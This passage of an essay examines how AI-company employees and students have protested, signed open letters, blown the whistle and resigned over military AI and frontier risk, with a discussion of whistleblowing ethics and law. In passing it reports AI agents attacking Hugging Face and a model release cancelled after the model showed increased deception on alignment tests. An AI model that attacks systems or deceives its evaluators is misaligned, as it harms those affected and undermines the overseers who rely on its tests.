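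The protesters had asked for much more, and nobody outside Microsoft can say how much they influenced the decision. Journalists had found a breach of the company's own rules, so Microsoft could act without taking a side in the war. Students have since organised over the same contracts.

### Letters about military AI in 2026

In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse any Pentagon contract that would use its AI for classified work. They were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but a promise to avoid only those uses would be hard for employees to check. They usually find out about misuse by seeing it or hearing from a colleague who has, and if the work is secret, most of them will never know whether the customer is keeping its promise.

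Google made the deal anyway. Lovely reports that it allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI in classified work for "any lawful use". OpenAI, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection and Amazon's cloud business also agreed to deals. Soon afterwards, staff at Google DeepMind in Britain voted to unionise, partly because of the military work. A union can't undo the contract, but it will still exist after people have forgotten the letter. The staff were the first at a frontier AI company to vote to unionise.

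Anthropic's managers had already refused to accept a similar deal unless the Pentagon guaranteed not to use the company's models for domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and cancelled its contract. OpenAI later agreed to a contract that, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, allows autonomous "kill chains", in which software takes part in every step from finding a target to attacking it. According to Curi, Anthropic's own researchers complicated its later attempts to settle with the Pentagon, which suggests that employees can hold a company to a principle it has defended.

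### The letter from 1,224 employees

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. By the next day 1,224 people had signed it, and the total later reached nearly 1,400. According to Notebookcheck, the organisers were two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI.

The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control the results. Competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, and nobody had the means to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

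They did not specify the tools. An obvious one would be a way to check that a rival that promises to slow down has done so. Outside experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would apply to all of them at once.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They didn't say how dangerous AI would have to become before anyone should, and they didn't mention extinction or promise to do anything themselves if the government refused. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who would have been more explicit about the danger, praises the wording because people could sign it whether or not they thought the time to slow down had come. But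 the request is so vague that a government could pay for a few studies of how to monitor data centres and fairly claim to have done what the signatories asked.

Some signatories added their own comments. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought the plan would work only internationally and warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*.

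OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*), and Meta declined to comment (Gold, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). So the employees were mostly not opposing management, though many who signed wanted their employers to go further.

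Andrew Trask counted the names from three companies on the first evening and compared them with staff numbers on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces the results:

| Company | Staff | Signatories | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, later guessed that between 8% and 10% of all frontier company employees had signed, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The 1,386 people who had signed by then would be about 5% based on Trask's staff numbers, and some of them worked at other companies. Her guess could still be right for researchers, since LinkedIn also counts salespeople and lawyers. The share was highest at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed, and lowest at the company that had not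 endorsed the letter. Anthropic may attract more people who worry about AI, but it is also easier to sign a petition when your chief executive has signed it.

In September, President Trump rejected an AI slowdown within two days of Amodei's call for one, which Altman and Elon Musk had supported. Trump told reporters in Ireland that whoever won with AI would win (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day he said the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". Some of his senior aides wanted more oversight. But a plan for an industry-funded regulator stalled after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia raised concerns with him, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Musk therefore helped hold up a body that might have supervised the slowdown he publicly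 supported.

On 29 September Trump had lunch with the heads of the main AI companies, promised never to "stifle" AI, and said there was wide agreement on self-regulation. Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* also reports that the United States and China had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. That is a small part of what the signatories wanted, but Trump made clear that he didn't want to cooperate much further with China while America was ahead.

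Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing an industry body to set safety standards, and Amodei asked for a limited exemption from antitrust law so that companies could cooperate (Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών της τεχνολογίας*). Both ideas are consistent with the letter, but it may not have prompted them, because the executives also had the attack on Hugging Face and public anger to consider.

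### Talks inside the companies

Employees had begun to organise privately well before Amodei's essay. After the Hugging Face attack, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, a colleague wrote that he had taken "the group chat public". The Irish Times carried a story in which a dozen employees told reporters that people were meeting in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and at private dinners. Some of them urged senior executives to pause development until better safeguards were ready.

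Two people said colleagues joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. A signer risks very little once a thousand other people have signed, and executives know this, which weakens the letters.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff tries to offer something more lasting. It began as an informal project to create stronger safeguards and help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Astral Codex Ten reports that it is supporting employees who want to organise and looking into other ways to help. Such a group could demand, for example, that a company bring in, by a particular date, the independent evaluators it has promised. Executives might welcome this, since outsiders would have more reason to believe a company's promises if its staff could make trouble when it broke them.

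OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at the beginning of October. One of them, Balesni, said the company had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for that. Whoever is right, other employees now have to guess which conversations might get them fired. More than two dozen people told Axios that researchers and executives inside the companies were still divided over whether to go on developing the most advanced models, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*.

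### Objections to employee power

One objection to engineers refusing military work is that voters choose a government to decide how the army fights, and nobody elected Google's engineers. People in Washington have made a similar complaint about AI researchers, and one source close to the administration told Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. But refusing to work for the army is different from giving it orders. A printer who won't print recruitment posters has not overruled parliament, because the government can go to another printer. This reply is weaker when skills are scarcer. If only 50 people in the country could do the work, their refusal would amount to a veto. The reply also fails for an employee who secretly sabotages a product. The objection applies least to the signatories of the July letter, because they asked an elected government to act.

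Customers have a stronger complaint if a company cuts them off halfway through a contract, particularly if a hospital or benefits office relies on the service. Google avoided this with Maven by finishing the contract and not renewing it. A petition doesn't show what employees who didn't sign it think. If 4% of staff sign, the other 96% may agree, disagree or not have read it. A vote, like the one British DeepMind staff held, is a much better way to find out.

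Critics also accuse employees of choosing fashionable causes. Someone who campaigns against an Israeli contract may never have asked what her company sells to other governments with bad records. That doesn't make the Israeli contract acceptable, and employees don't have time to investigate every customer. But the critics are partly right, because a company can't sensibly drop whichever customer is in the news. Employees can answer the criticism by asking for a rule that applies to every customer, such as Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance of civilians, and then looking for breaches.

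The hardest objection to employees refusing work is that a rival will take the contract, as happened after Google left Maven and again after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Employees may still refuse because they don't want to take part, but then they can't claim to have stopped the work. To stop it, they would need to organise at several companies, seven in the Pentagon's case. Astral Codex Ten imagines OpenAI's managers ordering researchers to adopt a model design that is harder to monitor, on the grounds that Anthropic will otherwise build it first. The researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if their own company tried it. If they would, OpenAI's managers could no longer use Anthropic to justify the order. Such an arrangement might be borderline legal, and Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model.

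### Which demands succeed

Employees have done best when they asked for something that required little sacrifice from the company, or that its executives were already inclined to do. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Staff told Curi that they had helped change the company's attitude to regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the change to the technology's rapid progress, and other sources said that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to influence it. These explanations are compatible, and they suggest that employees can influence a decision that is still open more easily than they can reverse one already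 made.

Employees have had much less success asking for a permanent say. In late 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter from Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, warning that the company's "warp-speed" approach to AI would damage democracy, jobs and the climate. They wanted working groups of non-managers to help decide whether and how their teams used AI. Amazon told Fortune (2025) that it was "categorically false" to say it had abandoned its climate commitments, but did not address the demand for a say. At Meta, more than 1,600 workers signed a petition in 2026 against a programme that recorded their computer use to train AI. Some of Meta's London staff then turned to a union, as Bansal describes. In the United States, only 1.3% of workers in professional and technical services belong to a union, according to Andrias.

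These are only the campaigns that reached the newspapers. When a manager quietly drops a bad idea because three people objected, there is usually no record of it, so employees probably win more small arguments than we know about. The engineer with the fraud model might do well to start with a small argument. If she and five colleagues asked the company to cancel the agency's contract, they would probably lose. They could instead ask for a rule that a person must check every flag before payments stop, with a start date and someone outside the team to confirm that the checks have begun. The rule would cost the company little, and it might have kept the man in his flat.

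## Warning the public and resigning

An engineer whose colleagues won't act with her can still report a danger on her own, resign, or do both. These are separate acts, though news stories often treat them as one. Resigning without explaining why warns nobody, and an engineer who sends her test results to a regulator may keep her job for years. Whistleblowing means reporting a danger or wrong at one's employer, without the employer's permission, to someone inside or outside the organisation who has the power to act.

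### De George's conditions and Davis's alternative

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known test of when an employee should blow the whistle. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* lists his five conditions:

1. The organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has told her immediate superior about the threat and concluded that he will do nothing effective.
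3. She has tried the other channels inside the organisation, as far as the danger to others and her own safety make this reasonable.
4. She has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right about the threat.
5. She has good reason to think that revealing the threat will probably prevent the harm at a reasonable cost.

Kenyon explains in *Repercussions and responsibility* that an employee who meets the first three conditions may blow the whistle, and one who meets all five must. The test is demanding partly because a mistaken report can badly damage an innocent company, and partly because whistleblowers usually suffer for it.

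The philosopher Michael Davis thought this theory fitted real whistleblowers badly. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he discussed Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather. The shuttle broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Boisjoly then testified to the presidential commission that investigated. His testimony couldn't save the crew, so a theory about preventing harm doesn't easily explain why he had to give it.

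Davis based the duty on complicity instead. On his view, an employee must speak out if her voluntary work for an organisation contributes to something she believes is morally wrong, and she believes the wrong will continue unless she reports it. Both beliefs must be justified and true.

Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, defends the older view and argues that Davis misread both it and the Challenger case. One could say, for example, that honest testimony made the next launch safer. Kline's main objection is that complicity can't explain why governments and the public encourage whistleblowers even when a company may lose its reputation and its staff their jobs as a result. That seems right, because the public wants to avoid the harm and cares little about whose conscience a report clears. But Davis better explains why the duty falls more on one person than another. If a cleaner and the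 engineer who wrote the scoring code both find out that the fraud model is biased, the engineer has more reason to speak.

Kenyon complains that neither theory considers the employee's circumstances. A co-founder with a fortune risks much less than a junior engineer whose visa depends on her job, so Kenyon thinks the co-founder has the stronger duty. De George's fifth condition allows for this to some extent, since a sacrifice that is reasonable for one person may ruin another.

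Another approach treats whistleblowing as part of how an organisation corrects itself. Jing (2024), in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, attributes this approach to Ceva and Bocchiola but objects that it suits organisations that are already open and well run. In a secretive organisation, someone still has to decide alone whether to speak out.

### Dangers that are probable but unproven

An engineer at an AI company can rarely show that its product *will* do serious harm. Suppose the fraud model reaches the agency still biased against clumsy English, and everyone above the engineer has ignored her. She can't name a claimant who will lose his payments, but she has test results that anyone can check, and the agency could act on them by having staff review the flags. She meets all five of De George's conditions, or comes close enough, and Davis's theory also requires her to speak.

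Now suppose her worry is a 10% chance of human extinction. A literal reading of De George's first condition is too strict here, as it was for the "probable danger" in NSPE's ruling, because it would exclude her case merely because the company will probably not kill anybody. If serious risks count, she may go public once she has tried her managers and the other internal channels. But she probably doesn't have to, because well-informed people who have seen the same evidence disagree about the 10%, and hardly anyone can believe that her own warning will probably prevent a catastrophe.

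That last requirement looks wrong when the harm is very large. Suppose a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people is 10% likely, and a warning has a one in 1,000 chance of averting it. The warning would save 800,000 expected lives, but the requirement would still excuse her silence because the warning would probably fail. It would be better to weigh the chance of success and the size of the harm against the harm that speaking could do, including if she is mistaken. But calculations like this could justify leaking almost anything, so she needs good evidence even more.

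Davis's theory has a different problem with uncertainty, because it requires the engineer's beliefs to be true. If the wrong is killing everyone, nobody can tell whether she had a duty to speak out until it is too late. The theory works better if the wrong is exposing people to a serious risk that they haven't accepted. A company can be doing that today even if everyone survives. But someone who believes that a careful company lowers the overall risk will deny that it wrongs anyone by building AI, and Davis's theory can't settle that disagreement.

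### David Parnas and the missile shield

David Parnas's resignation over the Strategic Defense Initiative is a good model of leaving on professional grounds. In May 1985 the Pentagon office in charge of the missile shield invited him to join a panel on the computing the shield would need. He was one of nine scientists on the panel and was paid $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). He resigned on 28 June and sent eight short essays with his letter.

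The essays that Parnas (1985) made public in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* start by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. If a slightly heavier lorry drives over a bridge, the bridge bends slightly more, so an engineer who tests a few loads can predict how the bridge will respond to loads in between. A large program has a vast number of separate states, and a small change in its input can produce a completely different result, so testing some of the states reveals little about the others.

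Programmers make military software reliable mainly by correcting it in use. Parnas described programmers flying by helicopter to Navy ships, and notes on debugging written on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. Nobody could correct software this way during a nuclear attack. The programmers would also have to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, which the Soviet Union could change on the day of the attack. People hoped that methods such as artificial intelligence, programs that write programs and mathematical proofs that a program is correct would help, but Parnas argued that none would be enough. He concluded that nobody could ever be confident the shield would work.

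He insisted that this wasn't a political judgement. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and had never objected to defence research, so supporters of the shield couldn't dismiss him as a pacifist.

His moral case depends on his technical one. Parnas (1988) subtitled his paper *SDI* "A Violation of Professional Responsibility". If a system cannot do what the public expects of it, an expert who keeps taking money to plan it helps to mislead the people who are paying. In one of his 1985 essays, Parnas had already answered the excuse that the project deserved its funding because it would produce good research even if the shield never worked. He argued that military funding was an inefficient and ineffective way to support computing research.

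The panel continued without him and reported that December. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that the software could be built with technology that could be available within several years, but only if the military planned the weapons and the software together. The panel preferred weapons that needed little central coordination, so that tests of a small part would indicate how the whole would perform. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, objected in a draft called *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. He was right, but Parnas's claim was about what engineers could do in practice.

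The panel gave Parnas more support than its conclusion suggests. It agreed that there were hard limits to how complex and reliable software could be, and called managing the battle the most important problem in the programme. It also had a more modest aim, so software too unreliable for the shield Parnas was judging could be good enough for the panel's. Parnas judged the shield by President Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", whereas the panel expected the first version only to stop enough warheads to make Soviet planners doubt that an attack would succeed.

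Anyone with some patience could follow the essays and look for a mistake, so readers didn't have to rely on his character or inside knowledge. He lost some influence over the report by resigning, but he would probably have been in a minority on the panel anyway. People who leave AI companies are rarely in such a good position, because their best evidence usually belongs to the company, and nobody has a comparable argument that advanced AI can't be made safe.

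### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, some people leaving OpenAI first had to work out whether they could criticise it at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there from 2022 to 2024, had tried to change the company from inside, but he found that its leaders listened to everyone, agreed, and then did nothing. When he left, OpenAI asked him to promise not to disparage the company as a condition of keeping shares he had already earned. He refused to sign but eventually kept the shares, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), which draws on New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of AI companies.

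After journalists reported the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and Sam Altman apologised. An agreement like this harms the public as well as the person who signs it. If former employees stay silent, nobody outside can tell whether they are satisfied or afraid of losing their money.

The next month, current and former employees of frontier companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticizing them over risks, to provide an anonymous way to report concerns to regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other methods had failed. OpenAI replied that its staff already had an anonymous hotline, but a hotline run by the company doesn't help much if the complaint is about the company's leaders.

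### Four resignations in 2026

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February in a *New York Times* essay about the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and careers, and she called the record of these conversations an "archive of human candor". She feared that a business built on advertising would learn to influence users in ways nobody understood. OpenAI had previously said it was looking for sustainable sources of revenue, but it didn't respond when Scripps News asked about her essay. Her objection was unusually specific, so readers can check later whether OpenAI did what she warned against.

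Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, posted a resignation letter on 9 February that was much vaguer. He wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) points out that he didn't give a specific reason for leaving. The letter didn't identify any decision that Anthropic could defend or reverse. It is hard to identify anything that either company changed because of these two resignations.

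Jacob Coxon attracted far more attention with a series of posts on 8 September. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, so his job was to make models more capable rather than safer. He had spent most of three years at OpenAI and four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". He also claimed that senior people softened their language in public but admitted their fear in private. According to the translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he urged other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions.

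The first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, made a similar complaint when he resigned in 2024, and his post got about 6 million. Paddo thinks Coxon's post spread so widely because people still working at the companies confirmed it. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in reply to Coxon, and Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reports. Paddo's explanation is good because one departing employee's account of his colleagues' beliefs is hearsay, but it becomes much stronger evidence when those colleagues agree.

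Critics pointed out that he had been at Anthropic only briefly, and that *The Wall Street Journal* had its story ready 18 minutes before he posted. Planning the announcement doesn't make it false. He also had a reasonable answer to doubts about his motives, since he left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still held a stake in OpenAI. The more serious limitation is that, by his own account to Axios, he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* adds that he found the company's efforts sincere, but had come to think that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

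Coxon was a whistleblower only in a loose sense, since he didn't reveal any hidden misconduct. He told the public how worried the people building AI were, and asked it to take the risks as seriously as they did.

According to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026), Anthropic replied that it had "always been transparent" about AI's benefits and risks and had built some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, the day after publishing his essay calling for a slower pace. But Coxon had suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable, whereas Amodei wanted to keep training them. The essay appeared four days after Coxon resigned, but the attack on Hugging Face and the July letter had already pushed the companies in that direction, so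 Coxon may have affected only the timing.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the end of September, after three and a half years. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 releases of frontier models and helped to draft the framework OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is too risky to release, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that the company's habit of releasing a system, finding the problems and fixing them was bound to produce failures, and that the failures would get worse as models became more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where one person's mistake shouldn't be enough to cause a disaster.

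Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* describes two changes he asked for. Companies should make more use of safety experts from other fields, and before building much more capable systems, they should have new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. A company could start on the first change next week, but the second could mean a very long pause, since nobody knows when such science will exist.

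OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators, improving its monitoring and making its test environments more secure, and that it held models back when necessary. It had some evidence for this, having cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after the model did badly on alignment tests and showed more deception. But Robinson was complaining about how the company worked between such decisions, and a cancelled release doesn't show that the next test environment is secure. Altman had already promised in September to let outside evaluators in, so it is hard to attribute any particular reform to Robinson's essay.

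### Whom the law protects

Anyone thinking of following these people, or of reporting a danger without leaving, has reason to worry about retaliation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Between 17 and 20 of them suffered retaliation, and between 13 and 17 had their careers damaged. The ranges allow for cases in which the facts are unclear. Four received death threats. Half first reported the problem to someone outside the organisation, without trying the internal channels that De George wanted whistleblowers to use.

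These cases came from lists of famous whistleblowers, so they leave out employees whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem, as well as those whom everyone ignored. The figures are a fair warning to someone planning a public fight with a large employer, but they don't show how risky it is to tell a manager about a bad test result.

Many American laws protect whistleblowers only on particular subjects. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, protects employees who report corporate fraud to an appropriate authority. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that under most such laws, an employer who retaliates may have to give the employee her job back and pay substantial damages. Sarbanes-Oxley could help someone at an AI company that told its investors a model had passed a safety test it had failed. But if the company has truthfully warned investors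 of a risk, even the risk that its product might kill everyone, it hasn't deceived them, so the Act would do little for an employee who thinks the risk is unacceptable.

The people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter made the same point, that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks of AI break no law. Federal employees have somewhat broader protection, because the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers them if they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses this act as a starting point for considering protections at AI companies, and observes that public employees are generally better protected than private ones, although private companies build most of the largest models.

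Public-sector protections sometimes cover a private company's staff when the government buys AI from it. The engineer with the fraud model, whose customer is a government agency, might therefore have more protection than a colleague who fears superintelligence. She can also describe a more specific danger. Even a law that protects people who report dangers that break no law may not help someone who can't say which system is dangerous or how it would hurt anyone.

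Beri and Baker want an office that would receive reports about AI from across the industry. People could contact it anonymously through a lawyer or a website, and it could advise those who weren't sure whether they had a case. It could also help foreign employees get visas, since some would have to leave the country if they lost their jobs. Beri and Baker also want whistleblowers to receive a share of any penalty, perhaps the 10% to 30% that American financial regulators offer. If a danger broke no law, there would be no penalty to share, but the advice and anonymity would still be useful.

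A law that protects an engineer for reporting to a regulator may not protect her if she posts the same information on social media, so she should talk to a lawyer before she posts anything or copies any files.

### What people gain and lose by resigning

Resigning can make a warning more believable, particularly if the person gives up money. Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but not evidence that he was right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

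The public also learns less from a resignation each time someone repeats the same general warning. Leike's complaint in 2024 that OpenAI had neglected safety was news. By October 2026, even Robinson admitted that announcing his resignation had become something of a cliché. His essay was still worth publishing because he could describe how the company prepared its releases, which few outsiders could do. Someone who can report only a feeling of dread will probably add little to what the public already knows.

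How much influence an engineer gives up by resigning depends on her job. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and worked on making models more capable, so he lost little influence over safety and stopped contributing to the work he feared. Robinson gave up more, because the public relies on safety reports and his successor may be less willing to argue about what goes into them. Yet he thought it was almost impossible to change OpenAI from inside at the speed it was moving, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. If he was right, he gave up less than his job title suggests. Yoshua Bengio's appeal to safety researchers to leave relies on a similar judgement that they can change little by staying.

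People who stay can easily overestimate their influence. Coxon told New York Magazine that working at one of these companies was partly a way to cope with feeling powerless, because someone who can watch the next model being trained feels safer than someone who can't. But employees do have access to information, even if they lack control. Former employees may learn what a new model can do much later than their old colleagues, and their warnings gradually go out of date.

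Some people who resign find another way to be useful. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, left in 2024 and later founded AVERI, which aims to audit AI companies so that they don't assess themselves. An auditor still needs the companies to give her access, but she can report what she finds without asking a manager whether it would delay a launch.

An engineer can also warn people first and decide about her job afterwards. If the engineer with the fraud model resigned with a letter like Sharma's, the claimants would be no better off, but a page of test results sent to the agency might get somebody to check the flags. She would do best to send it while she still works there, because the agency will probably ask whether the latest version has the same fault, and she can't rerun the test after she leaves.

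## How students have refused, protested and organised

A company can dismiss an engineer who refuses a task, but students who refuse to apply have no salary or unvested shares to lose. Companies also pay for access to students. According to #NoTechForICE's *Students Launch Campaign Targeting Palantir* (2019), the data company Palantir paid $24,000 a year for membership of a Stanford forum for computing and electrical engineering, and $20,000 a year for access to one department at Berkeley. Such agreements let a company read students' CVs and meet them at information sessions, so protesters know where to find its recruiters.

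Student protests about technology often mix three claims. The first, "I will not build this", is about the student's own responsibility, and is the only one that bears directly on what engineers must answer for. The second, "The public should decide whether anyone builds this", is about democracy, and people in any occupation could make it. The third, "This threatens my job", is about the student's own interests. Those interests matter, but whether a system destroys or creates jobs does not settle whether its builders did anything wrong.

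### The research stoppage at MIT

In November 1968, during the Vietnam War, three physics graduate students at MIT discussed what they could do about the military's use of science. They founded the Science Action Coordinating Committee, and a one-day halt to research followed on 4 March 1969 (*Research Stoppage Focuses On National Science Goals*, Physics Today, 1969).

Many professors shared their worries. Fifty senior faculty members had signed a statement, reproduced in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968), warning that the misuse of science threatened the existence of mankind. But students and professors disagreed over whether to call the protest a strike, according to Inside Higher Ed. *Speaking Truth to Power*, a book review in *Science*, explains that many professors thought a strike was naive and aimed at MIT as much as at the government. The professors formed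 their own group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, and persuaded the university to endorse a day of discussion. Students could attend it or strike.

In 1969, the Science Action Coordinating Committee's *March Fourth Student Statement* called on scientists and engineers "to assert responsibility for the fruits of their research". It also complained that the military had too much influence over national priorities, and that graduates who couldn't find university posts were ending up in military work, such as designing missile guidance systems.

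Groups at 40 or more universities took part. Several thousand people attended the talks at MIT, and The Michigan Daily estimated that about half of MIT's 7,400 students joined the discussions. Yet MIT's press office announced that research was continuing at a nearly normal level. Both reports could be true, since students could hear a talk and then return to the laboratory, and many undergraduates had no research to stop.

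In a *Public Statement*, the physicist Jerrold Zacharias and 17 other professors supported the discussion but objected to the stoppage. They thought it prejudged the questions people were meeting to discuss and implied that the interrupted research was antisocial, when very little research at MIT was. They also argued that research takes years and can't be turned off for a day. At Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, 80 of the 1,200 scientists worked double shifts to protest against the stoppage.

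The professors had a point about the interrupted research. The students themselves had said they were asking people to stop work "not because your work is, in itself, objectionable" but to protest against the context in which they did it. A biologist who left her harmless experiment for a day had joined a demonstration without refusing to build anything.

Refusing a military job would have been harder because physicists were struggling to find work. At the January 1969 meeting of American physicists, 1,285 people registered with the job placement service and 167 employers came. Two years earlier, there were 895 people and 272 employers. The number of job seekers per employer had risen from about three to nearly eight, so a weapons laboratory could easily replace a student who turned it down.

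Barely a year after the stoppage, MIT announced that it would give up the Draper Laboratory, which designed missile guidance systems. The stoppage alone does not explain the decision. According to the review in *Science*, the administration seriously considered the move only after students tried to storm the building later that spring. The clearest result of the 4 March stoppage is the Union of Concerned Scientists, which still exists.

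### Pledges not to work for Google

Niloufar Salehi was finishing a computer science doctorate at Stanford in 2018 when a Google recruiter emailed her. She wanted to object to Project Maven, the Pentagon drone programme that Google's own staff were protesting against. She doubted that replying to one recruiter would achieve anything, so she and other students wrote a pledge instead.

In MoveOn's *Students Pledge to Refrain from Interviewing with Google*, signatories promised not to interview with Google until it left Maven and committed to never developing military technologies. They also promised to avoid any other technology company that failed to reject the use of its products as weapons. This was a much larger sacrifice than avoiding Google alone, because several of the biggest technology companies wanted military contracts.

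Nearly 100 students had signed the pledge when Gizmodo published *Students Pledge to Refuse Job Interviews at Google*. Google had told its employees the week before that it would not renew the Maven contract, so the pledge can't have caused that decision. The students wanted no military technology at all, and the promise about weapons that Google published the same month fell well short of that.

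No Tech for Tyrants, a British student group of between 10 and 30 people, began at Cambridge, Oxford, St Andrews and Edinburgh. In 2021, after Google dismissed two AI ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the group asked students to pledge to refuse jobs there. Huck's *The radical student activist group taking on big tech* reports that signatories would hold out until Google met its own employees' demands for accountability. The idea is good because a company that expects to lose recruits when it dismisses a critic has a reason to listen to her first, but the pledge needs far more signatories than a small group is likely to find.

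The campaign No Tech for Apartheid opposes Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. In its *The Pledge*, students promise "not to take jobs or internships at either company" until the companies end the contract. The New Arab's *Over 550 students boycott Google, Amazon over Israel ties* gave an early count in 2022. According to Engadget's *More than 1,000 students pledge not to work at Google and Amazon*, the total had passed 1,100 by 2024, close to the organisers' goal of 1,200. Google and Amazon kept the contract. The signatories described themselves as science and engineering students and young workers, though nobody seems to have verified this.

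### The campaigns against Palantir

Palantir has faced the longest student campaign. Its software helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports immigrants, manage investigations and plan raids. VICE News' *College kids are vowing not to work for Palantir* reports that in September 2019 more than 1,200 students at 17 universities pledged not to apply for, interview for or accept jobs at Palantir "while the company is engaged in the business of deportation". Mijente, a Latino campaign group, organised much of the effort. It focused on campuses because Palantir needed graduates and recruited at particular universities.

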